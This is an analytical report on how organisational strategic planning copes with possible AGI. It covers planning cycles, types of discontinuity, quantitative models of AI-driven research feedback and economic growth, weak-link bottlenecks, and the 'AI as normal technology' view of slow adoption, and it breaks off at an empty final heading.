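# Strategic planning when artificial general intelligence may break with past trends

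## What strategic planning assumes about technology, and what AGI is said to change

Strategic planning means setting goals several years ahead and deciding now what to build, buy, hire or teach to reach them. Companies, ministries and armies do it, mostly expecting technology to change at a pace they can follow. Some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level, would prove that expectation wrong. Others expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and computing did, and see little reason to plan differently. A hospital or power company that plans to 2035 is relying on one of these views, even if its planners don't know about the disagreement.

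### How organisations make long-term plans

The US federal government is a convenient example because its planning rules are public. They appear in *Agency Strategic Planning* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the White House. OMB recommends that each agency set two to five strategic goals, with two to five objectives under each. The agency must describe the staff, technology and money that each objective will require. The U.S. Code also requires it to name the "key factors external to the agency and beyond its control" that could interfere with its goals. An annual performance plan turns the goals into targets for the current year and the next. Agencies review progress every year and rewrite the whole strategic plan every four years.

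So a plan has goals, a forecast of conditions, commitments and a schedule of review. The review schedule is slow. For the plans covering fiscal years 2026 to 2030, OMB wanted draft goals by the end of May 2025 and publication about eight months later, in February 2026. Agencies published the previous plans in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and those plans were to run into 2026. OMB lets an agency adjust its plan early when outside events demand it, but OMB reviews the adjustment and the four-year cycle doesn't change.

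Technology enters strategic planning through the forecast. Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (2016) lists the medium-term economic outlook, population projections and carbon emissions from aviation as examples of official British forecasts. The simplest forecasting method is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster works out how fast a measured series has been changing and extends the series at that rate. If passenger numbers have grown by 2 per cent a year for two decades, an airport expects about 22 per cent more passengers in ten years and sizes its terminal accordingly.

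*Rethinking Strategic Planning* (Mintzberg, 1994), a management scholar's polemic against the planning departments of large firms, argues that an organisation can plan only if it can control its environment, predict how that environment will change or assume that it will stay the same. Igor Ansoff, whose 1965 book *Corporate Strategy* helped to make planning popular, had defined a firm's "planning horizon" as the period over which it can forecast to within about 20 per cent. Mintzberg asks how any firm could know that period in advance. He cites the forecasting expert Spiros Makridakis, who thought it "practically impossible" to forecast discontinuities such as technological innovations. He adds that plans are hard to correct, since changing one part means recalculating the rest. Mintzberg is hostile to planning, and OMB's provision for early revision answers some of his complaint. But his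 objection does not depend on AI, and the argument about AGI largely applies it to a harder case.

### Watching for change

Planners have worked on the problem for half a century. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, observed that most of the firms caught out by the oil crisis of the 1970s had modern planning systems. He urged managers to respond to weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change that nobody can yet forecast precisely. Ansoff (1980), in *Strategic issue management*, compared periodic planning with a system that deals with signals in "real time".

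Horizon scanning is the organised search for such signs. The Government Office for Science defines it in *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* as a systematic examination of information for threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". Analysts go through politics, economics, technology and other domains in turn, looking for developments that official statistics do not yet cover. They may then sort the forces they find by impact and uncertainty, which Civil Service Quarterly calls "driver analysis". Britain's environment ministry built up such a scanning capability in 2024 and 2025. A case study of it, *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025), pairs the scanning with reports on global "megatrends".

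This report uses "trend-based sensing" for the common practice of collecting present signals and extending the trends they seem to form. In scenario planning, planners write several distinct accounts of how the world might go and test a policy against each, without having to pick the most likely one. *The Futures Toolkit*, the Government Office for Science's manual for civil servants, includes both, so a department can easily use trend-based sensing and skip scenario planning.

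### What the definitions of AGI do to a plan

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions of AGI in use. Their own is close to the one above, but it covers economically valuable work in general, not only cognitive work. Other definitions on their list require an AI to match the best human professionals, pursue goals on its own, or automate nearly all AI research.

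Unlike the other terms, "transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. It means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which forecasters often translate into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The research group Convergence Analysis points out that AI could be transformative without being general. A narrow system that made energy nearly free would qualify, and so would one that let a dictatorship defeat its rivals and entrench itself. AGI could also exist without being transformative, for example if a company had it in its own data centre while the economy outside went on much as before.

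A planner therefore has to ask which event would affect the plan. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it later enters widely used products, and when it then measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. A ministry that defends power grids against cyberattack has to base its plans on the first event, since a dangerous capability can do harm before most people have access to it, but one that plans teacher training can usually wait for evidence of the later events, which gives it more notice.

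A change of wording can move a forecast for AGI by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the "full automation of labor", which sounds like much the same thing. Both forecasts are three years old and of little use now, but a 69-year gap between the answers to such similar questions is a good reason never to copy a date for "AGI" into a plan without its definition. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

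### Jumps, trend breaks and planning breaks

A discontinuity is a change that one would not expect from the earlier trend. People use the word in at least three senses, and a simple example with invented numbers can show the differences.

A jump is a single step worth many years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose the best score on a test has risen by 2 points a year for decades, and then one new system raises it by 30. That is fifteen years of progress in one step, even if the score goes back to rising 2 points a year afterwards. The research project behind AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures jumps this way and finds that steps of more than about ten years are rare in the history of technology. It rates a jump around AGI as unlikely, but does not consider the arguments for one decisively refuted.

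A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate rather than a one-time jump, so no single year need look like a leap. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year is 34 per cent larger after a decade. If growth shifts to 10 per cent and stays there, the economy is 159 per cent larger after a decade, nearly twice the size the old trend implied.

A planning break is a change, smooth or not, that overturns a plan's assumptions faster than the organisation can revise the plan. Suppose each of an agency's cases takes a skilled person 40 hours. AI can at first handle one-hour tasks, and that length doubles steadily every six months. After two and a half years, AI can handle 32-hour tasks but has not completed any of the agency's cases, so a planner who extends the agency's records forecasts that it will complete none next year either. Six months later, AI can handle 64-hour tasks, long enough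 to cover the whole caseload. Suppose the agency notices at once but needs eighteen months to rewrite its plan, change its hiring and get out of its leases. By the time the new plan takes effect, AI can handle 512-hour tasks, about thirteen working weeks, but the agency has reorganised around what AI could do eighteen months earlier.

In that example, the underlying rate stayed constant, with no jumps. The agency was surprised because its work had a threshold and it was slow to adapt. A firm that could reorganise in three months might have had no break in its planning. Evidence against jumps, such as the record AI Impacts relies on, is therefore little reassurance to an organisation with a four-year cycle.

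In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine everything that people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happening in ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If every process sped up equally, history would just run faster, but people's thinking and the timetables of many institutions would not speed up. They suggest that a closer analogy is a century with its normal amount of technological change in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

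At ten times the usual pace, a four-year American plan would have to cover forty years' worth of technical change, and nearly seven years' worth would pass during the eight months of drafting. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a separate argument, at length, that AI could produce something like that pace. The thought experiment shows only that even a perfectly smooth acceleration would be enough to make the planning cycle too slow.

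Economists' and engineers' talk of "continuous" progress is less reassuring than it sounds, for the same reason. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects "merely very powerful" AI to come before incredibly powerful AI. By the weaker kind he means AI that could raise economic growth to, say, 50 per cent a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in about twenty-one months. Christiano expects years to pass between the two stages, and this counts as the gradual view.

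Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes the "sudden emergence" of AGI from an "explosive aftermath". In a sudden emergence, AI systems stay mostly inconsequential until one suddenly becomes extremely capable. In an explosive aftermath, capabilities grow very quickly once AGI exists, though AGI itself may arrive gradually. According to the wiki entry *Sudden emergence*, people who talk of a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean.

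The two hypotheses call for different preparations. Sudden emergence would give almost no warning, so planners would need to have any protection in place beforehand. An explosive aftermath could follow years of visible progress, but leave very little time to act at the end of them. The first hypothesis now looks weak in its pure form, because systems well short of AGI have already been consequential, with ChatGPT alone reaching 100 million users within two months of its launch. An explosive aftermath is still a serious possibility.

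### The strong claim, the moderate claim and the rival

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the boldest version of the case against ordinary planning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still greater intelligence on ever shorter timescales. He called the result a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that his fellow novelists already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable within decades. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

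This claim is hard to use in a plan. If nobody can say anything about the world after a certain date, planners have no basis for preferring one commitment that matures after that date to another. They can only shorten the planning period or try to influence how the transition begins. Vinge allows for the second option, writing that people are free to "establish initial conditions". He also breaks his own rule twice, by extending the trend in computer hardware to get his dates and by reasoning by analogy about what life after the singularity might be like. So even he treats prediction past that point as very poor but not impossible, and this weaker claim is more useful to a planner.

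The moderate claim is that familiar models of technology adoption are a poor guide to AGI. Those models describe people choosing a product. A few buy it early, most follow, and ownership over time forms an S-curve. Convergence Analysis argues that "adoption" is the wrong way to think about powerful AGI agents, because the pace of change would depend on the agents' capabilities and goals. Sarma and colleagues make the milder point that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, shortening the delays seen with earlier technologies. On either account, planners can still forecast, but they would get the rate of change wrong if they took it from history.

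The rival view is that firms, courts and schools will absorb AI over decades, as they absorbed electricity and computing, slowly enough for ordinary planning to keep up. Its supporters sometimes describe AI as a "normal technology".

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares the two positions and accepts part of each, concluding that AI's typical effects will be predictable but its rare ones could still be extreme. One of his tests for telling the positions apart is close to the idea of a planning break. If labour markets, education and law adapt within years, that is evidence for continuity, whereas AI overwhelming them within months would be evidence against it. The test is sensible, but an organisation with an eight-month drafting schedule would get the worse result too late to prepare.

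A planner who cannot wait for that answer has to begin by asking how fast AI could improve itself and the economy could grow, and how fast organisations would adopt AI. Both speeds are disputed, but the planner can check estimates of them against past technologies and data from 2025 and 2026. With some view of the odds, the planner can search an existing plan for its load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would force the plan to change, and work out which failures trend-based sensing would miss. Those failures are worth writing scenarios about. Rehearsing the scenarios helps the planner find actions that work with or without AGI. For actions that can wait, the planner decides in advance which observations will trigger them.

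## Judging whether AI could speed up its own progress and the economy's growth

Many technologies have helped improve themselves. Faster computer chips, for example, run better chip-design software. But people have always done most of the research, and the number of people has limited how much an economy can produce. AGI might remove both limits. AI that did AI research could speed up its own progress, and AI that did most other jobs could let the workforce grow as fast as factories can build machines. Forecasts of explosive change rely on at least one of these mechanisms, and a person can believe in one without the other.

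### The research feedback loop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the British mathematician I. J. Good, who anticipated Vinge's argument in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once a machine far surpassed people at all intellectual activities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is not certain. An improved machine is better at research, but its predecessors have already found the easier improvements. If each improvement takes twice as much work to find as the last and makes the machine only one and a half times as productive, progress slows even with no humans involved.

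Tom Davidson, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, has modelled this contest between better researchers and harder problems with several sets of co-authors. A simplified version needs only two equations. Let K be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let A be the level of the software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. Suppose that

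A = K^r.

Whenever K doubles, A rises 1.6-fold if r is 0.7, twofold if r is 1, and 2.5-fold if r is 1.3. While people do the research, K grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as good does twice as much research per day on the same chips, so (in suitable units)

dK/dt = A = K^r.

Dividing by K shows that research effort grows at a proportional rate of K^(r−1). With r above 1, that rate rises as research accumulates, and progress keeps accelerating. With r below 1 it falls. Suppose that the first doubling of A after automation takes a year in each case:

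| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | All ten (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 39 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months | 3 months | 5.4 years |

At r = 1.3 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 6.8 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. Some limit would stop the process first, but the curve could still describe a large part of the climb. (Ord also uses the letter r, for the exponent in a different equation, dA/dt = kA^r. The threshold is 1 there too, but other values don't carry over.)

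A value below 1 does not rule out a sudden change, because automation would also add a great many researchers at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They divide the amount of text OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount an AI generates to do one day of a human researcher's work. If expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, the result is between 2 million and 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ.

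Suppose this makes research only ten times as fast on the first day, and r is 0.7. The first doubling then takes about five weeks instead of a year. Later doublings take longer, and the pace returns to its old level after nearly eight doublings in total, or 2.6 years, when the software is about 200 times better. All of this could happen between two revisions of a plan that an organisation rewrites every four years.

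### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has become more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories just under 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives an r of 1.07, just above the threshold for explosive progress.

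Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses data on language models and computer vision. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses computer vision data, and Erdil and colleagues (2024) use data on computer chess. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives only a range.

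| Estimate | Data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | several domains | none | 1–4 |

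Most central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values well below it. Chan and colleagues give reasons why the estimates could be too high or too low. The data come from years when laboratories were adding chips very quickly, so the estimates may count gains from hardware as gains from software. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. The measures of research effort are also crude. Ho and Whitfill, for example, counted the people who had published papers in each field.

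Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed near Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and nothing else got in the way. Their assumption that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress looks generous. Ord and Tadepalli assume at most a doubling, since people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With exactly a doubling and the same r, reaching that speed would take about two years, a difference that would hardly matter to a planner. Davidson and Houlden allow for a wide range of values and for an eventual limit on software. They find a 60 per cent chance that AI able to replace AI researchers would compress at least three years of progress into one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress at least ten, though they put little faith in the exact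 numbers.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs from across the published evidence, and progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of them. He doesn't treat that figure as a probability. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten, so planners can't say whether AI progress would keep accelerating.

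Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each improvement in AI has helped AI researchers. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past data, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points make research 2.7 times as productive, or about 15 per cent more productive per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its models had made them four times as productive. That is 9 per cent per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

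But their conclusion depends on r. If r is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold drops to about 8 per cent per point, which the engineers' figure already exceeds. That figure is also an average over more than a year, so the latest points may have been worth more than the first ones.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. The staff see the newest systems first, but their careers and shareholdings also depend on those systems. Most of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the sample may over-represent those who take explosive growth seriously.

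### Workers that a factory can build

The second mechanism doesn't require AI to improve further once it can do people's jobs. Economists often describe output, Y, with a formula such as Y = C^0.35 × L^0.65, where C is capital (buildings, machines and software) and L is labour. With a fixed workforce, doubling the capital raises output by only 27 per cent, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. Investment therefore can't keep such an economy growing for long without new ideas.

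If machines can do every job, a country that doubles its machines also doubles its workforce, so its output doubles. The growth rate then depends on how cheaply it can build a worker. Suppose the country reinvests a quarter of its output, and 5 per cent of its machines wear out each year. If £1 million worth of machines, including AI workers, produces £400,000 a year, the economy grows by 5 per cent a year. If the same machines produce £1 million a year, it grows by 20 per cent. Growth at that rate could continue without new ideas. If the AI workers also did research that made machines cheaper or better, the growth rate itself would rise from year to year, which is what economists usually mean by explosive growth.

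Davidson set out such a loop in a 2021 report. For much of history, new ideas allowed the population to grow, and more people produced more ideas. In Davidson's version of the loop, AI systems take the place of people. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he gave a probability of more than 30 per cent that human-level AI would arrive in time for economic growth to reach 30 per cent a year by 2100. An economy growing that fast doubles in about two years and eight months, while the US economy, at its usual 2 per cent, takes 35 years.

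Economic growth can also speed up AI progress. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two feedback loops besides the one in software: AI could design better chips, and it could help build more of them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies already have a version of this, because better models bring in money that pays for more chips. So AI progress could accelerate even if r is below 1. But the pace would be limited by how fast people or robots could build chip factories and power stations, which now takes years.

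Explosive progress in software might also do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Computers can check quickly whether a new algorithm is faster, so AI can practise improving algorithms millions of times. It gets far less practice at settling a labour dispute or running a care home. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to software, mathematics and similar fields is more likely in the near term than a general one.

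### Shortages of chips, experiments and time

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other preliminary work, and only 10 per cent on the final training of its models. If research needs researchers and chips in fairly fixed proportions, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

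In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer that question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but the two models they fitted gave opposite answers. Chan and colleagues explain that a software explosion remains possible if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, but looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Researchers have already used very small models to make successful predictions about large ones, but some improvements show their value only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains otherwise.

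Ord adds the objection that each round of improvement takes time, because a new system has to exist before it can help design the next one. He proves that if a round can never take less than some minimum time, progress may be faster than exponential but can't become infinite in finite time. Frontier training runs can last three months or more. If every round needed one that long, a five-year plan would cover at most twenty rounds.

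The proof rules out infinite progress, but planning doesn't depend on whether progress could be infinite. If each of the twenty rounds only made the software twice as good, it would end up about a million times better. Rounds could also get shorter because, as Forethought argues, better algorithms speed up experiments and training. A minimum length for each round limits progress much less than a shortage of chips would, unless each round brings only a small gain.

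### Weak links

Some tasks may stay human, and these could hold back both research and the economy. How much they do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is zero if production needs every task in fixed proportions. At 0.5, total output Y follows a simple rule:

1/Y = the average of 1/y over all tasks,

where y is the output of each task. Start with every y at 1, so that Y is 1 too. If AI makes 90 per cent of the tasks unlimited, 1/y falls to zero for those and stays at 1 for the other tenth. The average is 0.1, and total output is 10. However good AI becomes at the 90 per cent, output never exceeds ten times its old level. Making 99 per cent of tasks unlimited allows a hundredfold increase. At the other end, unlimited amounts of something that makes up 2 per cent of the tasks raise output by only 2 per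 cent.

These caps assume that people whose tasks are automated stop working. If they all move to the remaining tenth of tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour, and the cap rises from 10 to 100. With 99 per cent automated, it rises from 100 to 10,000. Tadepalli proves the general formula for AI research, where moving staff between tasks is fairly easy. In the wider economy, not every accountant can become a surgeon or an electrician, so the true cap over a planning period would probably lie between the two figures.

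Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, argues that such weak links explain why computers have changed the economy so little. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desk today holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. On this account, growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

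Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measured the process in American data. Within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, and it accounts for about half of past growth. The figures are still preliminary. The abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced in February gave a gap of at least 5 points, on a slightly different measure.

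Economists who emphasise weak links make forecasts that depend heavily on the scenario, and even they have one that would wreck most long-term plans. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports a result in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the economists' fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. At that rate, an economy doubles in under six years.

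Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey also thinks the two camps differ mainly over how much weak links will constrain growth. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough sets off an explosion, even though some tasks are hard to automate.

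Tadepalli estimates how fast the tasks in AI research that only humans can do are being automated. He measures AI progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, so a human share of 10 per cent falls to 4 per cent after one doubling and 1.6 per cent after two. In the example above, with nobody changing jobs, the fall to 1.6 per cent would raise the cap on output from tenfold to about sixtyfold. At the pace Tadepalli uses, two doublings take less than nine months. But the estimate comes from 96 timed tasks on a test of software and research work, and it does not apply to nursing or bricklaying.

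The history of computing is weaker evidence against explosive growth than Jones's comparison suggests. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of all tasks only doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the cap on output by ten. Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, so we should expect decades of ordinary growth whether or not an explosion follows. The journal version of Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* calls faster growth "distinctly possible". The history of computing does show that spectacular progress on some tasks isn't enough to speed up growth. AGI that did most cognitive work would still leave physical work to people until robots improved, and that alone could hold growth down for years.

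A planner also has to ask how quickly the economy reaches a cap. A tenfold rise in output means annual growth of less than 5 per cent if it takes fifty years, but 26 per cent if it takes ten. Jones warns that weak links may hold back the benefits of AI without holding back its dangers, since breaking one link can be enough to do great harm. Someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software could attack the financial system long before growth statistics showed anything unusual.

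### A century of progress in a decade

The compressed century in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* was a thought experiment, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also think it likely that AI will bring about a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. Their argument is mostly quantitative. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. At first AI's contribution is too small to matter. Once it rivals the human contribution and keeps growing, total research effort starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

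The figure for AI comes from three trends. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, and Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after the main training add roughly another threefold. Together, these trends improve the best models as much as if training computing power alone were growing more than thirtyfold a year. Developers are also accumulating chips to run the models.

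A compressed century means doing in ten years the research that the world would do in the next hundred if research effort grew by 5 per cent a year. This would require effort to slightly more than double every year. If researchers got in each other's way so much that doubling their number raised progress by only 41 per cent, effort would have to triple every year. Both rates are far below the growth in AI's cognitive work. The argument also doesn't require r to be above 1, as long as developers keep adding chips.

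The argument needs AI that can stand in for human researchers across most fields, and growth that continues for years afterwards. The trends date from early 2025 or before, and a thirtyfold annual gain can't last a decade if chips, electricity or money run short. The argument also counts thinking, but much of science is limited by other things. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. If overall progress depends on the slow fields, as the weak-link models imply, even a huge increase in thinking might bring only a few decades' worth of technology in ten years. That would still be several times the usual amount for a plan that runs to 2036.

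### What a planner would have to believe

Research feedback will matter to a ten-year plan ending in 2036 only if AI takes over nearly all AI research several years before then. Chan and colleagues extend recent trends and project that by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take an expert several months. They say the possibility of full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. On either view, the planner can't assume that automation will come after the plan ends.

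The planner must then believe either that r is above 1 on the chips available, or that the first jump in research speed will be large. The second is easier to accept. In the earlier example, a tenfold jump gave 2.6 years of very fast progress with r at only 0.7. The gains must also reach the field the plan covers. A bank planning its computer security should expect them to arrive almost at once, because attacking software is close to the work AI researchers do. A drug company planning clinical trials could see AI improve a thousandfold while each trial still takes years.

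Labour replacement requires the planner to believe more. AI and robots must do well over half of all tasks by the early 2030s, including physical ones, and firms must be able to build these workers cheaply and in large numbers. If they reach only half, output at most doubles in the example without retraining. Over ten years that is growth of 7 per cent a year, enough to upset a forecast of electricity demand but far below 30 per cent. A firm whose work is all done at a computer could lose its business well before the national figures changed, so it needs to believe only that AI will do its tasks. In every case except the attack on software, the planner must also believe that organisations will put the machines to work within the ten years, which supporters of the "normal technology" view deny.

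## Judging whether adoption would still take decades

Even if AI took over its own research and improved as fast as Chan and colleagues think possible, hospitals, courts and firms might need twenty years to put the new systems to use. In that case, a ministry planning to 2036 might see little change by then. The case for ordinary planning is that even AGI would not much speed up diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use.

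### Four stages at different speeds

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't mean unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes four stages in a technology's development and spread. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. In early adoption, people start to use the products, and in adaptation, organisations, professions and laws change to suit them. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of a product and individuals using AI to create simple apps as an example of early adoption.

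The dispute is mostly about the last two stages, early adoption and adaptation, and some invented numbers show why they matter so much. Say invention takes 2 years, innovation 3, early adoption 5 and adaptation 15, one after another, for a total of 25 years. If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the total falls only to 23.2 years. If it makes innovation ten times as fast too, the total is still 20.5 years. But if early adoption and adaptation also take half as long, the total falls to 10.5 years, and a plan to 2036 has to allow for nearly all of the process.

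In *AGI is not a milestone*, a follow-up from May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning the tasks it can solve, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give it. However capable an AI is, it can't fully replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run experiments on patients. So nobody can predict a system's effects from its test scores at release. The atomic bomb was unmistakable when it worked and changed world politics at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI "has no implications for how businesses should plan".

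If adoption still takes decades, planners will have more time to revise their plans, but no better grounds for extending past trends. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, says that AI's social impacts three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess", even if capabilities stay as they are. It mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 predictions about AI technology proved "eerily accurate", while his predictions about its social effects mostly got the direction wrong.

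### Factories, computers and hidden investment

Those who expect adoption to take decades rely mainly on historical evidence. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) recalls that electrifying factories took about forty years. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

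A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Owners who swapped the engine for an electric motor and kept the shafts gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and house them in a cheaper, single-storey building. But that usually meant building a new factory, and an owner whose old one still worked had good reason to wait.

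Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm assigns 10 of its 100 employees to redesign its procedures around a new technology. It sells less with the same payroll, so its measured productivity falls. Years later the new procedures raise sales, and measured productivity jumps because the accounts never recorded the redesign as an investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern *The Productivity J-Curve*, after its shape on a graph. They estimate that counting the unrecorded investment that accompanied computers would have put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 per cent above the official figure. Disappointing productivity figures in the first years of AI are therefore weak evidence that it isn't working.

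Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies the same idea to countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding credits America's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools across industries. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from Ding's work that using AI widely matters more than building AGI first. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese AI models were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, but thought China lagged significantly in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training.

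The history is a good guide to why diffusion is slow, but a weaker one to how long it will take with AI. An office can get AI over its existing internet connection, without putting up a new building. It can also ask AI to help redesign how it works, which factories could not do with electric motors.

### Concessions in 2026

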